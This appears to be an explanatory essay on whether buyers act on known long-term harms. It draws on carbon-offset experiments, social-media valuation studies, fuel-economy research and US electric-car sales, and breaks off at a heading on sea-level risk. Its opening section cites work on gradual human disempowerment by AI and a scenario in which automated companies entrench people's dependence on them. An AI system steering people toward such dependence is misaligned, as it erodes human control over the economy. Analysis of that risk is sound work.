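# Do people act on known long-term risks when they buy? Climate change, offshoring and what they suggest about AI

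## How a purchase can respond to a long-term risk

Many ordinary purchases add a little to a harm that builds up over years. Burning a litre of petrol adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and the resulting warming lasts for decades. Buying an imported television may add to the pressure on a factory town, although economists dispute whether offshoring did more harm than good overall. Buyers often know something about these effects when they pay. Whether this knowledge changes what they buy matters for policy, because governments need to do less about a harm that buyers limit themselves.

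The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. It lists consumer choice, including boycotts and buying in line with one's values, alongside voting as an explicit way in which people steer the economy and the state. It also expects AI to weaken these controls, since people whose labour earns less have less to spend. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which automated companies sell people a great many goods at very low prices. By the time people agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The story is a thought experiment and doesn't prove what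 will happen, but evidence can address whether people keep buying products they believe to be harmful. If they do, nobody can rely on shoppers to restrain the companies that make those products.

Some campaigners hope for such restraint. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, called for a public boycott as a last resort, and Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, described a campaign called QuitGPT. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of US adults hold that view, while card data reported by Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, show how few pay for it. But people can think AI is developing too fast without thinking their own subscriptions speed it up.

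### What a buyer has to believe

Knowing that a harm exists is not enough to change what someone buys. A passenger may accept that the climate is warming but not know that flying contributes to it. Even if she knows this, she may expect the plane to leave with or without her. Unless she believes that staying home would reduce the harm, she has little practical reason to do so, though she may have a moral one.

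Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, asked 2,000 US consumers about this last belief. Each respondent estimated how one change in their own habits, such as cutting yearly fuel use from 400 gallons to 200, would affect worldwide consumption. On average across eight such changes, 54% expected the world total to change by exactly as much as their own consumption. Another 38% expected a smaller effect, and most of that group expected none. Some of them wrote that other people would use whatever they gave up, but more wrote that one person is too small to matter.

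Economic theory gives the doubters part of their case. When one buyer cuts back, the price falls by an amount too small to notice. Millions of other buyers respond to that tiny fall, however, and their extra purchases add up to a definite share of the original cut. Kaufmann and colleagues derive the share that survives:

surviving share = S′ / (S′ − D′)

Here S′ is the change in the quantity that sellers offer when the price rises by a dollar, and D′ is the change in the quantity that buyers want, which is negative. Suppose a one-dollar rise leads sellers to offer two more units and buyers to want one fewer. The share is then 2/(2 + 1), so a person who gives up three units lowers total output by two. In this model, buying less reduces output, but by less than the amount given up. The exception is a market under a binding legal cap on output, where the cap fixes the total and one buyer's restraint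 only lets someone else buy more.

These beliefs matter because many people care more about reducing a harm than about avoiding a part in it. In the same survey, half of the respondents would pay to reduce their own contribution to a harm only if the total harm also fell. Only 19% placed the same positive value on reducing their contribution whether or not the total fell.

### A million buyers and two products

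Some long-term risks fall on the buyer, while others fall mostly on strangers. A cheap refrigerator that wastes electricity costs its owner more in later bills, and a buyer who thinks ahead and chooses a more efficient one keeps all the savings. Economists call a harm an external cost when it falls on people other than the buyer and is not included in the price. Who bears the harm changes what a well-informed and entirely rational person will do.

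Imagine a million people who each need one unit of some product. One version costs $100 and does $60 of harm, which spreads evenly over all million of them. A clean version costs $130 and does no harm. A person who buys the $100 version suffers only a millionth of the harm from her own purchase, or $0.00006. She saves $30. Her total cost, price plus her share of everybody's harm, depends on what the others do:

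| What the other people buy | Her cost if she buys the $100 version | Her cost if she buys the $130 version |
|---|---|---|
| All buy the $100 version | $160 | $190 |
| Half buy each version | $130 | $160 |
| All buy the $130 version | $100 | $130 |

In every row, the harmful version leaves her $30 better off. Everyone else faces the same figures, so if they all consider only their own costs, they all buy the harmful version and bear a cost of $160 each, compared with $130 each if they had all bought the clean version. Together they lose $30 million, even though no one has misjudged the prices or the harm. The temptation is to free ride, which means leaving others to pay for something that benefits everyone.

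The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, analyzed such situations in general as a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each person has a choice that is best for him whatever the others do, but he is better off the more of the others avoid that choice. Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraint even if nobody else joins them. In the example, each person bears a total cost of $160 if everyone buys the $100 version. People who buy clean do better than that only when fewer than half of all buyers choose the $100 version, so k is 500,001. If a tenth of the population boycotts the $100 version, each boycotter's total cost is $184, which is worse than if no one had tried. If 60% boycott it, each boycotter's total falls to $154, but people who stayed out bear only $124, so every member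 still has a reason to leave.

Voting differs from buying because a ban applies to everyone. Banning the $100 version would raise each person's price by $30 and remove $60 of harm. Each of the million people could therefore buy the harmful version and vote to ban it without being inconsistent. Researchers call this pattern the vote-buy gap, and experiments on egg buying have looked for its causes.

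Schelling's main example was ice hockey. One player told *Newsweek* in 1969 that skating without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it "because the other guys don't". He said nobody would mind a rule requiring helmets. Another, Don Awrey, vowed to start wearing one after seeing a fellow player's head injury, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston could see he hadn't. When players voted in secret ballots, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), they almost always favoured making helmets compulsory. The calculation differs from that for the two products, because a helmet mostly protects its wearer. Players feared losing an edge over their opponents, and some also feared ridicule. If everyone has to wear a helmet, no player loses his edge or his standing by wearing one.

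Not everybody free rides. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) reports on a laboratory market in which cheap production harmed third parties and costlier production reduced the harm. Many buyers and sellers persistently preferred the responsible product, which sold at a premium. In the two-product example, a buyer will pay the extra $30 if she weighs other people's losses at least half as heavily as her own. Some people meet that demanding standard, but it becomes harder to meet if the buyer thinks the market will offset part of her cut. If the market offsets half of it, her $30 prevents only $30 of harm, and she has to care about strangers as much as about herself to break even.

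### Harm that arrives in thirty years

A buyer has less reason to hold back from a purchase when the harm is far off, even if she will bear it herself. This is because people discount the future, giving a later cost or benefit less weight than the same amount today. At a yearly rate r, a harm of H dollars that arrives in t years counts today as H/(1 + r)^t. A harm of $1,000 in 30 years is worth about $412 today at 3% a year and $231 at 5%. People discount partly for a financial reason, since $412 invested at 3% grows to $1,000 in 30 years and could pay for the damage, and partly out of impatience. So if two buyers know the same facts, one who discounts at 3% would pay $300 now to avoid the harm and one who discounts at 5% would refuse.

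Discounting can also remove the case for a ban. The example above counted the $60 of harm as a cost in today's money. If the harm arrives in 30 years instead, a discount rate of 3% makes it worth just under $25 now. That is less than the extra $30 for the clean product, so the million buyers would vote the ban down. They would support it only at rates below about 2.3%. Free riding and discounting can produce the same sales figures, but they respond differently to a law that binds everyone. Such a law solves free riding, while people who discount heavily may not want it. Some of the people who will live with the harm in 30 years are too young to shop or vote today, so choosing a high rate is partly a decision to give their losses less weight.

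### What people say and what they buy

Researchers learn what people want mainly from stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what people say they would choose, as in a survey. A revealed preference is what their actual choices imply they want, given the prices and options they faced. The two often disagree, and the difference between the concern people express and what they do is called the attitude-behaviour gap. A purchase is not necessarily better evidence of what people want than a survey answer.

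In the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, 86% of respondents said they would pay something to reduce harms such as carbon emissions or low wages, and the median offer was $50 for an effective one-ton cut in carbon dioxide. Respondents did not have to pay what they offered, and giving a generous answer may have made them look or feel good.

Purchases can also mislead observers about what buyers care about. Someone who saw only the sales figures in the two-product example would see a million people choosing the harmful version and might conclude that they did not mind the harm. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that when a clean and a dirty product are otherwise interchangeable, a buyer who switches to the clean one may change prices in a way that leads another buyer to choose the dirty one. Buyers who understand this have no reason to pay more for the clean product, so it may sell no better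 than the dirty one even if all of them care about the harm. Sales then give only a lower bound on how much people care, and an observer who takes them at face value will underestimate support for a law.

The clearest demonstration is an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students, reported in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked students how much they would need to be paid to switch off TikTok for four weeks, and told them that a randomly drawn offer might later become real, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Users wanted $55 on average if everybody else carried on, but they would pay $24 on average to have it switched off for all participants at their university. Students who did not use TikTok wanted it gone even more. Instagram users wanted an average of $47 to quit alone and would pay $6 to have all participants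 quit together.

A student who opens TikTok every day therefore shows that she prefers using it to being the only one without it, but not that she is glad it exists. The mechanism is also harsher than in the example of the two products, where other people's purchases hurt everyone equally. Here, each new user makes it more uncomfortable to stay out, which pushes more people to join. Among users who wished the platforms did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for continuing to use them.

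The experiment studied college students, who are not typical buyers, and four weeks without an app is a much smaller change than a permanent ban. The results also depended on how the question was asked. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform when the question involved money, but only 33% said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. Even with these limits, the experiment shows that we can't infer approval from heavy use alone.

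### What to ask of each case

In real markets ignorance, cost, free riding, discounting and indifference all push sales in the same direction. The following questions help to tell them apart:

- What did buyers and governments know, and when did they know it? A delay before the evidence was clear means something different from a delay after it.
- Who bears the harm? Buyers who ignore a cost that will fall on themselves are not free riding, and the explanation has to lie elsewhere.
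- What did the alternative cost, in money, quality or trouble? A refusal to pay $30 more says little about what people would do for $3.
- Did purchases change, and by how much?
- What did law or technology do? A ban or a cheap substitute can empty the shelves of a harmful product without any buyer having become more willing to make a sacrifice.

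## Flights, electricity and carbon offsets: what buyers pay to cut emissions

Most people say they would give up money to limit climate change. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published the results in 2024. According to the press release *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024), the sample was 129,902 randomly selected people, about 1,000 in most countries. The four economists told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, that most people in 114 of the 125 countries were willing to pay. In the richest fifth of countries, an average of 62% were willing.

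Respondents also guessed how many people in their country would say yes. The average guess was 43%, according to Our World in Data, and people guessed too low in every country. This pessimism may reduce giving, because many people give more to a common cause when they expect others to give too. The boycott in the earlier two-product example needed more than half of all buyers, so people who expect 43% to join would expect to lose by joining, even if 69% were willing.

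People could say yes to the interviewer without paying anything. The question, as worded in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, did not say who would receive the money or what it would achieve. The sum was not trivial, since a household that takes home €3,000 a month would give €30 a month, or €360 a year. If keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air cost €100, that would pay for 3.6 tonnes a year. Since the early 2010s, several experiments have offered people the chance to pay real money for much smaller cuts in emissions.

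### Offsets for a flight

A carbon offset is a payment to a project, such as tree planting, that is meant to remove or prevent as much carbon dioxide as the buyer's purchase releases. Many airlines offer one during booking. Sebastian Berger and three colleagues at the University of Bern used a Swiss airline's records to find out how many passengers accept. Skift (2022) reported that the data covered 63,520 bookings made on the airline's own website between August 2019 and October 2020, about a fifth of its sales. Only 4.46% of these bookings included an offset. The researchers estimated that the median willingness to pay was zero and the mean was about €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In December 2021, a permit to emit one tonne in the European Union cost more than €90.

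In an earlier survey, passengers at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport said they would pay far more, an average of €25 per tonne. Ryanair's experience is closer to the Swiss figure. Its director of sustainability said that less than 3% of customers use its offset programme, according to InsideHook's *Everyone Is Into the Idea of Eco-Friendly Travel*.

Price does not seem to have been the main obstacle. According to *Nahezu keine Bereitschaft zur Kompensation von privaten Flugreisen* (2022), a University of Bern press release about the Swiss research, neither the cost of the offset nor the length of the flight affected whether passengers paid to offset. Passengers who ordered a vegetarian meal were about twice as likely to pay, which suggests that the few who did had different values from other passengers.

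Booking records are still a rough measure of what passengers would pay to cut emissions. They don't distinguish a passenger who would have paid €5 per tonne, but not the airline's price, from one who would have paid nothing. They also leave out people who stopped flying because of the climate. More than half of the period fell during the pandemic, when the people who still flew may not have been typical passengers.

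### Emission permits in Mannheim

Löschel, Sturm and Vogt (2013), in *The demand for climate protection*, measured willingness to pay for a different product, permits from the European Union's emissions trading system. Companies covered by the system need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they release, and the EU limits the number of permits. Buying and cancelling a permit lowers that limit, so total emissions should fall.

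In March 2010 the researchers invited 202 residents of the German city of Mannheim to their institute and paid them €40 each to take part. They told the participants about climate change and the trading system, and said they would cancel any permits the participants bought. Each participant then saw five prices, drawn at random from a range of €2 to €50 per tonne, and wrote down how much to buy at each one, in units of 100 kg. A final draw decided which of the five prices applied to the actual sale, so nobody had a reason to give a false answer.

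Participants asked for nothing in 62% of these decisions, so the median willingness to pay was zero. The mean was about €12 per tonne. A few people made most of the purchases, with the largest fifth of requests accounting for about 91% of the carbon.

Although the median was zero, participants showed some interest at low prices. In the study by Löschel and colleagues, 59% of participants wanted a permit at one price or another. When the price was €10 per tonne or less, the median request was 100 kg, which cost at most €1. The participants were probably somewhat greener than the city as a whole. About 23% said they would vote for the Green Party, roughly twice its share at the previous state election, though the party's support was also rising in polls that year.

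### Offsets for a grocery delivery

The largest of these experiments took place in February 2020 in a German supermarket's online shop. Rodemeier (2025), in *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, observed 255,376 shoppers who did not know they were in a study. At checkout, most of them could tick a box to offset the 2.4 kg of carbon dioxide that an average delivery emits. The standard price was 24 cents, or €100 per tonne, and 13.5% of the customers who placed an order paid it.

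To test whether buyers cared about the carbon, Rodemeier varied the offer at random. Some shoppers saw a lower price for offsetting the same 2.4 kg, while others saw the same price for two or four times as much carbon. Cutting the price by 18 cents raised the share of shoppers who bought the offset by 2.2 percentage points, but quadrupling the carbon to 9.6 kg did not raise it. On this evidence, shoppers were willing to pay nothing, on average, for the carbon itself. Those who bought the offset seem to have been paying for something else, perhaps the satisfaction of having given something, which economists call "warm glow".

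The result changed when the shop told customers that it was paying the rest of the cost. Offsetting an extra 7.2 kg then raised the share of customers who bought the offset by 3 percentage points, and an 18-cent price cut raised it by 5. The extra offsetting had three-fifths of the effect of the price cut, so it was worth about 11 cents to shoppers, or €15 per tonne. Rodemeier's own estimate, which uses all the offers in this part of the experiment, was €16. A fuller model that also used repeat purchases gave €13. These values are far below the harm a tonne causes, which is $185 by one estimate he cites.

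Several months later the supermarket emailed its customers a survey. Those who replied said they would pay an average of 57 cents to offset 2.4 kg, or €238 per tonne, even after Rodemeier dropped the highest tenth of the answers. The survey was anonymous, so he could not match people's answers to their purchases, and customers who cared about the climate may have been more likely to reply. He also warns that purchases of a few cents may not show how people value carbon when more money is at stake.

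### How the median can be zero when the mean is not

The median is what the middle person would pay if everyone were ranked by amount, and the mean is the total divided by the number of people. If 96 of 100 passengers would pay nothing and the other four would pay €25 per tonne, the median is zero and the mean is €1 per tonne. The Swiss airline's bookings roughly follow this pattern.

Löschel and colleagues calculated the €12 figure from Mannheim differently, dividing the average spending per decision, €3.37, by the average quantity bought, 283 kg. People who bought nothing add zero to both spending and quantity, so they do not lower the result. The €12 is therefore the average price per tonne of the carbon that participants chose to buy, and it depends partly on which prices the researchers offered. It does not show that a typical resident of Mannheim would pay €12 to remove a tonne.

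| Experiment | What people could buy | Median per tonne | Mean per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss airline, 63,520 bookings, 2019–2020 | Offset for a flight | €0 | About €1 |
| Löschel and colleagues, 202 residents, 2010 | EU emission permit, then cancelled | €0 | About €12 |
| Rodemeier, 255,376 shoppers, 2020 | Offset for a grocery delivery | Below €25 | €0 to €16 |

In Rodemeier's study, fewer than one customer in five bought the offset even when it cost them only 6 cents and the shop said that it was paying the other 18. Six cents for 2.4 kg is €25 per tonne, so the median customer must have valued the offset at less than that, although Rodemeier did not estimate a median himself.

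The mean shows how much money voluntary payments could raise. Löschel and colleagues suggest that the median matters for politics, because a government needs the support of the voter in the middle. But each of their participants decided alone what to pay, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody promised them others would pay too. In Rodemeier's email survey, 67% of respondents said they would support a carbon tax, which everyone would have to pay, although only 13.5% of customers had bought the offset at its full price. These were survey answers rather than votes, but they fit the free-riding explanation better than indifference.

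### Whether distrust explains the refusals

Buyers have some reason to doubt that offsets work. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2022) criticised airlines for suggesting that offsets greatly reduce or eliminate the climate impact of flying. Several airlines ignored the warming caused by nitrogen oxides and water vapour at high altitudes. The group found that customers paid an average of €9 to €30 per credit, depending on the airline, and considered even the highest average far too low to cover the cost of cutting aviation's emissions.

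A buyer who values avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide at V euros, and thinks an offset has a probability q of working, will pay up to q × V for it. For distrust alone to reduce the €238 in Rodemeier's survey to the €16 in his experiment, q would have to be about 7%. Few people who gave an offset so small a chance of working would call it helpful. Rodemeier also asked customers how effective they thought the programme was, and adjusting for their doubts changed his estimates little.

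Distrust is also a poor explanation for the buyers' behavior. Those who trusted the tree planting enough to pay for it should have preferred four times as much of it, but demand did not rise. Distrust may explain more about the people who refused, because anyone who thought an offset was worthless had no reason to care how much carbon it covered.

The Mannheim experiment gives the best evidence about people who decline to buy, because it offered permits instead of tree planting and asked non-buyers for their reasons. Of the non-buyers, 52% said they did not think their buying permits would reduce emissions in Europe. This could mean that they distrusted the trading system, or that they thought one person's purchase was too small to matter. Löschel and colleagues favour the second reading, which resembles what many American consumers told Kaufmann and colleagues. Distrust of the system was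 also common, with 41% of non-buyers saying that the permit market does not work and that the government should use bans and rules. Only 7% distrusted the institute that ran the sale. Some non-buyers' reasons were unrelated to the permits, as 42% said they already behaved in a climate-conscious way.

Doubts about offsets probably lower demand, but they can't explain most of the difference between surveys and sales. The median request was zero even for permits, which had a clearer effect on emissions than tree planting.

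### Shoppers who do not think about the climate

*Do consumers really care about sustainability?* (Andrade and colleagues, 2024) found in six studies in Brazil, the UK and the US that most people buying everyday goods did not consider the environment at all. They thought about price, brand and appearance, which are easier to notice in a shop, even when one of two options was plainly greener, as when vegetables were offered with and without plastic wrapping. The environment became a dominant consideration only for products that people already associate with it, such as bags and reusable cups. Among people with strong beliefs about sustainability, fewer than half considered it. These findings challenge the usual explanation for the attitude-behaviour gap, that shoppers weigh the environment against price and quality and decide that the greener product costs too much.

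If shoppers compare the options and reject the greener one, a label that tells them what they already know should do little, and the price has to change. If they never think about the environment, a reminder could change what they buy at no cost to anyone. Andrade reports that people were more likely to consider the environment when they saw an eco-label. That supports the idea that shoppers overlook it, though those who consider it won't necessarily pay more for a greener option.

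Neglect can't explain all the refusals in the offset experiments. The participants in Mannheim had just seen a presentation on climate change, and 41% of them bought nothing at any price. The German supermarket placed its offer next to the shopping basket, where customers were checking their orders, and more than four-fifths of them declined. At least some of these people must have considered the offer and turned it down.

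Supermarket customers noticed the offset but paid little attention to how much carbon it covered, perhaps because few people know whether 2.4 kg is a lot. When the same shoppers saw a larger amount on a later visit, they became about 2 percentage points more likely to buy. The result was borderline statistically significant, but it suggests that some of the apparent indifference came from having nothing to compare the amount with.

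Shoppers can also pay for a claim they do not understand. In the online research in *Consumer understanding of climate targets is low and hard to improve*, participants gave up an average of $6.49, about 26% of a gift card's value, to get a card from a company with a "carbon neutral" target instead of one with no target. Few of them understood the term well. The researchers had just given them the money, and acknowledge that some participants may have chosen what they thought the researchers wanted. The result suggests that people sometimes care about the climate when they choose a product. Warm glow may explain the choice, since participants paid a good deal for a promise whose effect they could not judge.

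### Green electricity and the power of doing nothing

Companies can sell a greener product without persuading customers to choose it if they make it the default, which is the option a person gets by making no choice. For example, an electricity supplier can put new customers on a green tariff and let them leave, instead of putting them on an ordinary tariff and letting them ask for the green one. Ebeling and Lotz (2015) studied this approach in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*. *Large but diminishing effects of climate action nudges under rising costs* (Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues, 2022) cites their study, among others, as evidence that defaults can strongly increase the number of people who sign up for green electricity.

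In an invented example, 10 of every 100 households choose green electricity when they have to ask for it, and 65 of every 100 similar households keep it when they have to ask to leave. At least 10% want it enough to act, at least 35% object enough to act, and the remaining 55% take whatever the supplier gives them. The two groups are equally concerned, but an observer would conclude from the first figure alone that hardly anyone cared, and from the second alone that most people did.

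Some people stay with a default because they never read the form, while others take the preset option as advice or can't be bothered to change it. So a high share of green contracts is weak evidence that customers would make a sacrifice for the climate. It does show that most customers don't mind the extra cost enough to opt out, which is useful to a supplier or government that wants to cut emissions.

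Berger and colleagues tested how much people will pay when they can leave a preset choice unchanged. Between December 2019 and February 2020, 11,159 customers used a large European airline's website to offset 30,522 trips. They could pay for tree planting, which is cheap but slow, cleaner aviation fuel, which is expensive but works immediately, or any mix of the two. For one economy passenger from Zurich to Los Angeles, the trees cost €12.82 and the fuel €416.79. Customers chose the mix with a slider, which started at one of six positions set by the website.

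About 43% of customers left the slider where it was. When the preset mix cost less than €50 more than the cheapest one, about half of them kept it. The share fell as the extra cost rose, and the effect disappeared at around €800. Most of the customers who moved the slider chose a cheaper mix. People evidently notice what a default costs them, but it can still lead many of them to spend sums they might not have chosen themselves.

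These customers had already decided to offset, unlike most passengers, who pay nothing. They spent about €50 each, which shows how much a committed minority will pay. The airline did not assign the six positions entirely at random, so the researchers caution that the results do not conclusively prove cause and effect. They also object to expensive defaults on ethical grounds, because poorer households may be especially likely to stick with them.

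Airlines can also offset emissions without leaving the choice to passengers, as easyJet at one time did for all its flights at no extra charge. This solved the problem of low uptake. According to Öko-Institut's *Scoping voluntary corporate climate action in the European aviation sector*, easyJet bought far more carbon credits than Ryanair and Wizz Air, which let customers choose. But it remained unclear whether the offsets were any good, and Carbon Market Watch found that easyJet paid as little as €4 per tonne.

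### Changing the price of lunch

Price changes can cut emissions without asking buyers to pay for a distant benefit. *Carrot, stick, or both?* (2025) describes a six-week experiment with meal prices in the cafeterias of EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. A combination of price incentives raised sales of vegetarian meals by 16.6% and cut emissions per meal by 11.3%, though the cut could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 18.2%. The researchers estimate that applying the same prices to all cafeteria sales in 2024 would have avoided about 335 tonnes of emissions, or 13% of the carbon footprint of the university's food.

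This worked without requiring diners to care about the climate, because those who switched to a vegetarian meal still got lunch and gave up only the difference between two dishes. A carbon offset gives its buyer nothing except the knowledge of having paid for it, which may be why halving its price in the German supermarket raised the share of buyers by less than one percentage point. The cafeteria experiment was short and took place at a single university, so diners elsewhere might not respond as strongly, and these diners might not have kept choosing vegetarian meals for years.

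## Cars and coastal homes: future costs that fall on the buyer

When someone turns down a carbon offset, the harm falls mostly on strangers. But the owner of an inefficient car pays for its fuel, and the owner of a low-lying coastal house may have to repair it after a flood or sell it at a loss. As with cigarettes, the buyer bears much of the later consequences. Free riding can't explain why buyers would ignore these future costs, so these markets show how well people look ahead when their own money is at stake.

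### What a fuel saving is worth

Suppose two cars are identical except that one uses less fuel and saves its owner $200 a year for ten years. The savings add up to $2,000 before discounting. At a discount rate r, their present value is:

200/(1 + r) + 200/(1 + r)^2 + … + 200/(1 + r)^10

This comes to $1,622 at 4% a year and $1,472 at 6%. A buyer who discounts at 6% and takes full account of fuel would pay up to $1,472 extra for the efficient car. One who counts only half of the saving would pay up to $736. Economists usually express this as the extra purchase price a buyer will accept to save one dollar of discounted future fuel costs, which is $1 for the first buyer and 50 cents for the second.

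Researchers infer the figure from how car prices respond to changes in fuel prices. A rise in fuel prices adds more to the cost of running an inefficient car than an efficient one, but doesn't change the cars themselves. Comparing the prices of efficient and inefficient cars isn't enough, because inefficient cars tend to be larger and more powerful, and people pay more for that. If a rise in fuel prices adds $1,000 more to one used car's expected fuel bill than to another's, and the first car's price falls by only $760 relative to the second's, buyers seem to be counting 76 cents of each dollar of future fuel costs.

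The same prices could also arise if buyers count the full fuel saving but discount it at a higher rate. In the example, a buyer who discounts at 6% and counts 76 cents of each dollar would pay $1,119 for the fuel saving, and so would a buyer who counts every cent but discounts at about 12%. Economists call 12% the implicit discount rate. To judge whether the buyer is short-sighted, they first have to decide what rate would have been reasonable.

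### Three estimates

Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, used sales records from about a fifth of US new-car dealerships between 1999 and 2008. When fuel rose by $1 a gallon, the most efficient quarter of used cars gained $1,945 in price relative to the least efficient quarter. For new cars the relative gain was only $354, but the most efficient quarter's market share rose by 21% and the least efficient quarter's fell by 27%. Manufacturers can build fewer inefficient cars when demand drops, whereas the stock of used cars is nearly fixed, so a change in demand mostly affects their prices.

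Busse and colleagues used these changes to calculate implicit discount rates under a range of assumptions about driving and demand. Their comparison of the most and least efficient quarters of cars gave rates between −7% and 10% for new cars and between 4% and 12% for used ones. A negative rate means that buyers paid more than a dollar today to save a dollar later. Most of the rates were close to or below the interest rates on car loans, and the researchers concluded that there was little evidence that buyers were short-sighted.

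Allcott and Wozny (2014), in *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox*, also studied how buyers respond to fuel prices, mainly using data on used cars sold at auction. They found that buyers count 76 cents of each dollar of future fuel costs at a discount rate of 6%, which they interpret as a moderate failure to look ahead. The two studies' estimates are closer than their conclusions. Allcott and Wozny calculate an implicit discount rate of just under 15% from their own data, and 13% from the used-car results of Busse and colleagues under the most similar assumptions. Much of the disagreement is over which interest rate to compare these with. Allcott and Wozny use an average of 6%, based on loan rates and stock market returns. Busse and colleagues point to borrowers who pay far more. In their data, the most expensive tenth of used-car loans charged over 16.9% a year after inflation.

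The lowest estimate comes from a mistake in the official mileage ratings. In November 2012, after a government audit, Hyundai and Kia admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of 13 models by one to six miles per gallon. The cars themselves had not changed, but their labels now showed a higher fuel bill. Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2021), in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, compared the prices of these models before and after the correction with those of models whose ratings had not changed. Prices fell by 1.2%, or just under $300, far less than the extra fuel would cost. At a discount rate of 4%, buyers counted 16 cents of each dollar of extra fuel cost for 2013 models and 39 cents for older ones.

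The table puts all three at 6%. Busse and colleagues reported discount rates, which Gillingham and colleagues converted into the figure shown.

| Study | What changed the expected fuel bill | Value placed on $1 of future fuel | Extra paid to save $200 a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busse and colleagues | Fuel prices | About $1.33 | $1,958 |
| Allcott and Wozny | Fuel prices | 76 cents | $1,119 |
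| Gillingham and colleagues | Corrected mileage ratings | 18 to 44 cents | $265 to $648 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from how the figures were calculated. Gillingham and colleagues estimated theirs directly, but some earlier work divided an average change in price by an average change in fuel costs. This shortcut gives the wrong answer when the prices of different models don't fall in proportion to the rise in their fuel costs. When Gillingham and colleagues tried it on their own data, their range of 18 to 44 cents became 40 cents to $1.01. The $1.33 was also calculated with the shortcut, so it is fairer to compare it with the second range.

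The answer also depends on what buyers expect fuel to cost. Allcott and Wozny got 76 cents by assuming that car buyers share the forecasts of oil traders, who usually expected high prices to come down. If buyers instead expect today's price to last, as surveys suggest the average American does, the estimate falls to 55 cents. Busse and colleagues used this second assumption, which made them more likely to find short-sightedness, but they still found little.

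The age of the car matters even more. In Allcott and Wozny's data, buyers of cars up to three years old counted 93 cents of each dollar of future fuel costs, while buyers of cars aged 11 to 15 counted only 26. Buyers of old cars may face higher borrowing costs, which would make their low offers partly reasonable. A first owner who plans to sell the car also has less reason to pay for efficiency if later owners won't.

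The most telling difference, though, is between a fuel price and a mileage rating. Petrol stations post their prices by the road, and drivers pay them every week or two. Even so, Allcott and Wozny found that car prices took up to six months to respond to changes in fuel prices. The Hyundai and Kia corrections mostly changed ratings by one to three miles per gallon, and a shopper may treat a car rated at 27 as no different from one rated at 29. Gillingham and colleagues considered whether buyers were just slow to learn about the new ratings, but the results changed only modestly when they left out sales from the first months after the correction, up to a full year. They can't tell whether buyers overlooked the rating, misunderstood it or cared little about later costs.

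Car manufacturers, who lose money if they misjudge this, seem to agree with the lower estimates. They told researchers they assume buyers want extra efficiency to pay for itself within one to four years. In the example, three years of savings come to $600. Overall, the evidence suggests that buyers respond strongly when fuel becomes more expensive and weakly to a small difference on a label, even though both can add the same amount to their bills.

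Buyers who overlook their own fuel costs can also add to climate damage. Allcott and Wozny put the climate damage from a gallon of petrol at 18 cents, about 5% of its price at the time. A buyer with an implicit discount rate of 15% overlooks about a quarter of the fuel bill, so in their calculation this neglect distorts car choices several times as much as the lack of a carbon charge. That comparison depends on a low estimate of the damage. A gallon releases about 9 kg of carbon dioxide. At the $185 per tonne that Rodemeier cites in his supermarket study, the damage would be over $1.60 per gallon, more than the neglected fuel cost.

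### Electric cars without the tax credit

An electric car can save its owner fuel and spare other people some emissions, but it often costs more to buy. Until 30 September 2025, the US government covered part of the difference with a tax credit of $7,500. Congress had set the end date in advance, and buyers hurried to beat it. Third-quarter sales were 40.7% higher than in the second quarter and 29.6% higher than a year earlier, according to Axios' *The EV hype was real* (2025).

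After the federal incentive ended, Americans bought an estimated 74,835 new electric cars in October, 48.9% fewer than in September, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *U.S. EV sales sink after federal incentive ends* (2025). The electric share of new car sales fell from 11.6% to 5.8%. Concern about the climate can't have halved in a month, so the change must have come almost entirely from the price and the deadline.

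The October drop exaggerates the lasting effect, however, because many people who would have bought in the autumn had already bought in the summer. It is better to compare the first half of 2025, when buyers could still claim the credit, with the first half of 2026, when they couldn't. The battery-electric share fell from 7% to 6% between those periods, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hybrid sales rise while battery electric sales remain lower* (2026). The figures are rounded, and other conditions may have changed between the two years, but this drop is much smaller than the one in October. Most people who were buying electric cars before the rush had reasons to buy one even without the $7,500 credit. Some probably cared about the climate, while others may have wanted lower running costs or liked the car.

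Wealthier buyers dropped out too. In the luxury market, the battery-electric share fell from 22% in the second quarter of 2025 to 14% a year later. Meanwhile hybrids, which use less petrol than conventional cars and had never qualified for the credit, reached a record 16% of all sales. That fits the view that many buyers will pay for efficiency when they have to change little else, although the figures don't show how many hybrid buyers would otherwise have bought an electric car.

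American sales are a poor guide to how widely electric cars can spread under other conditions. Electric cars made up 7.8% of new cars sold in the US in 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book's *EV Sales Crashed as 2025 Ended* (2026), compared with about 25% worldwide.

### The price of a rising sea

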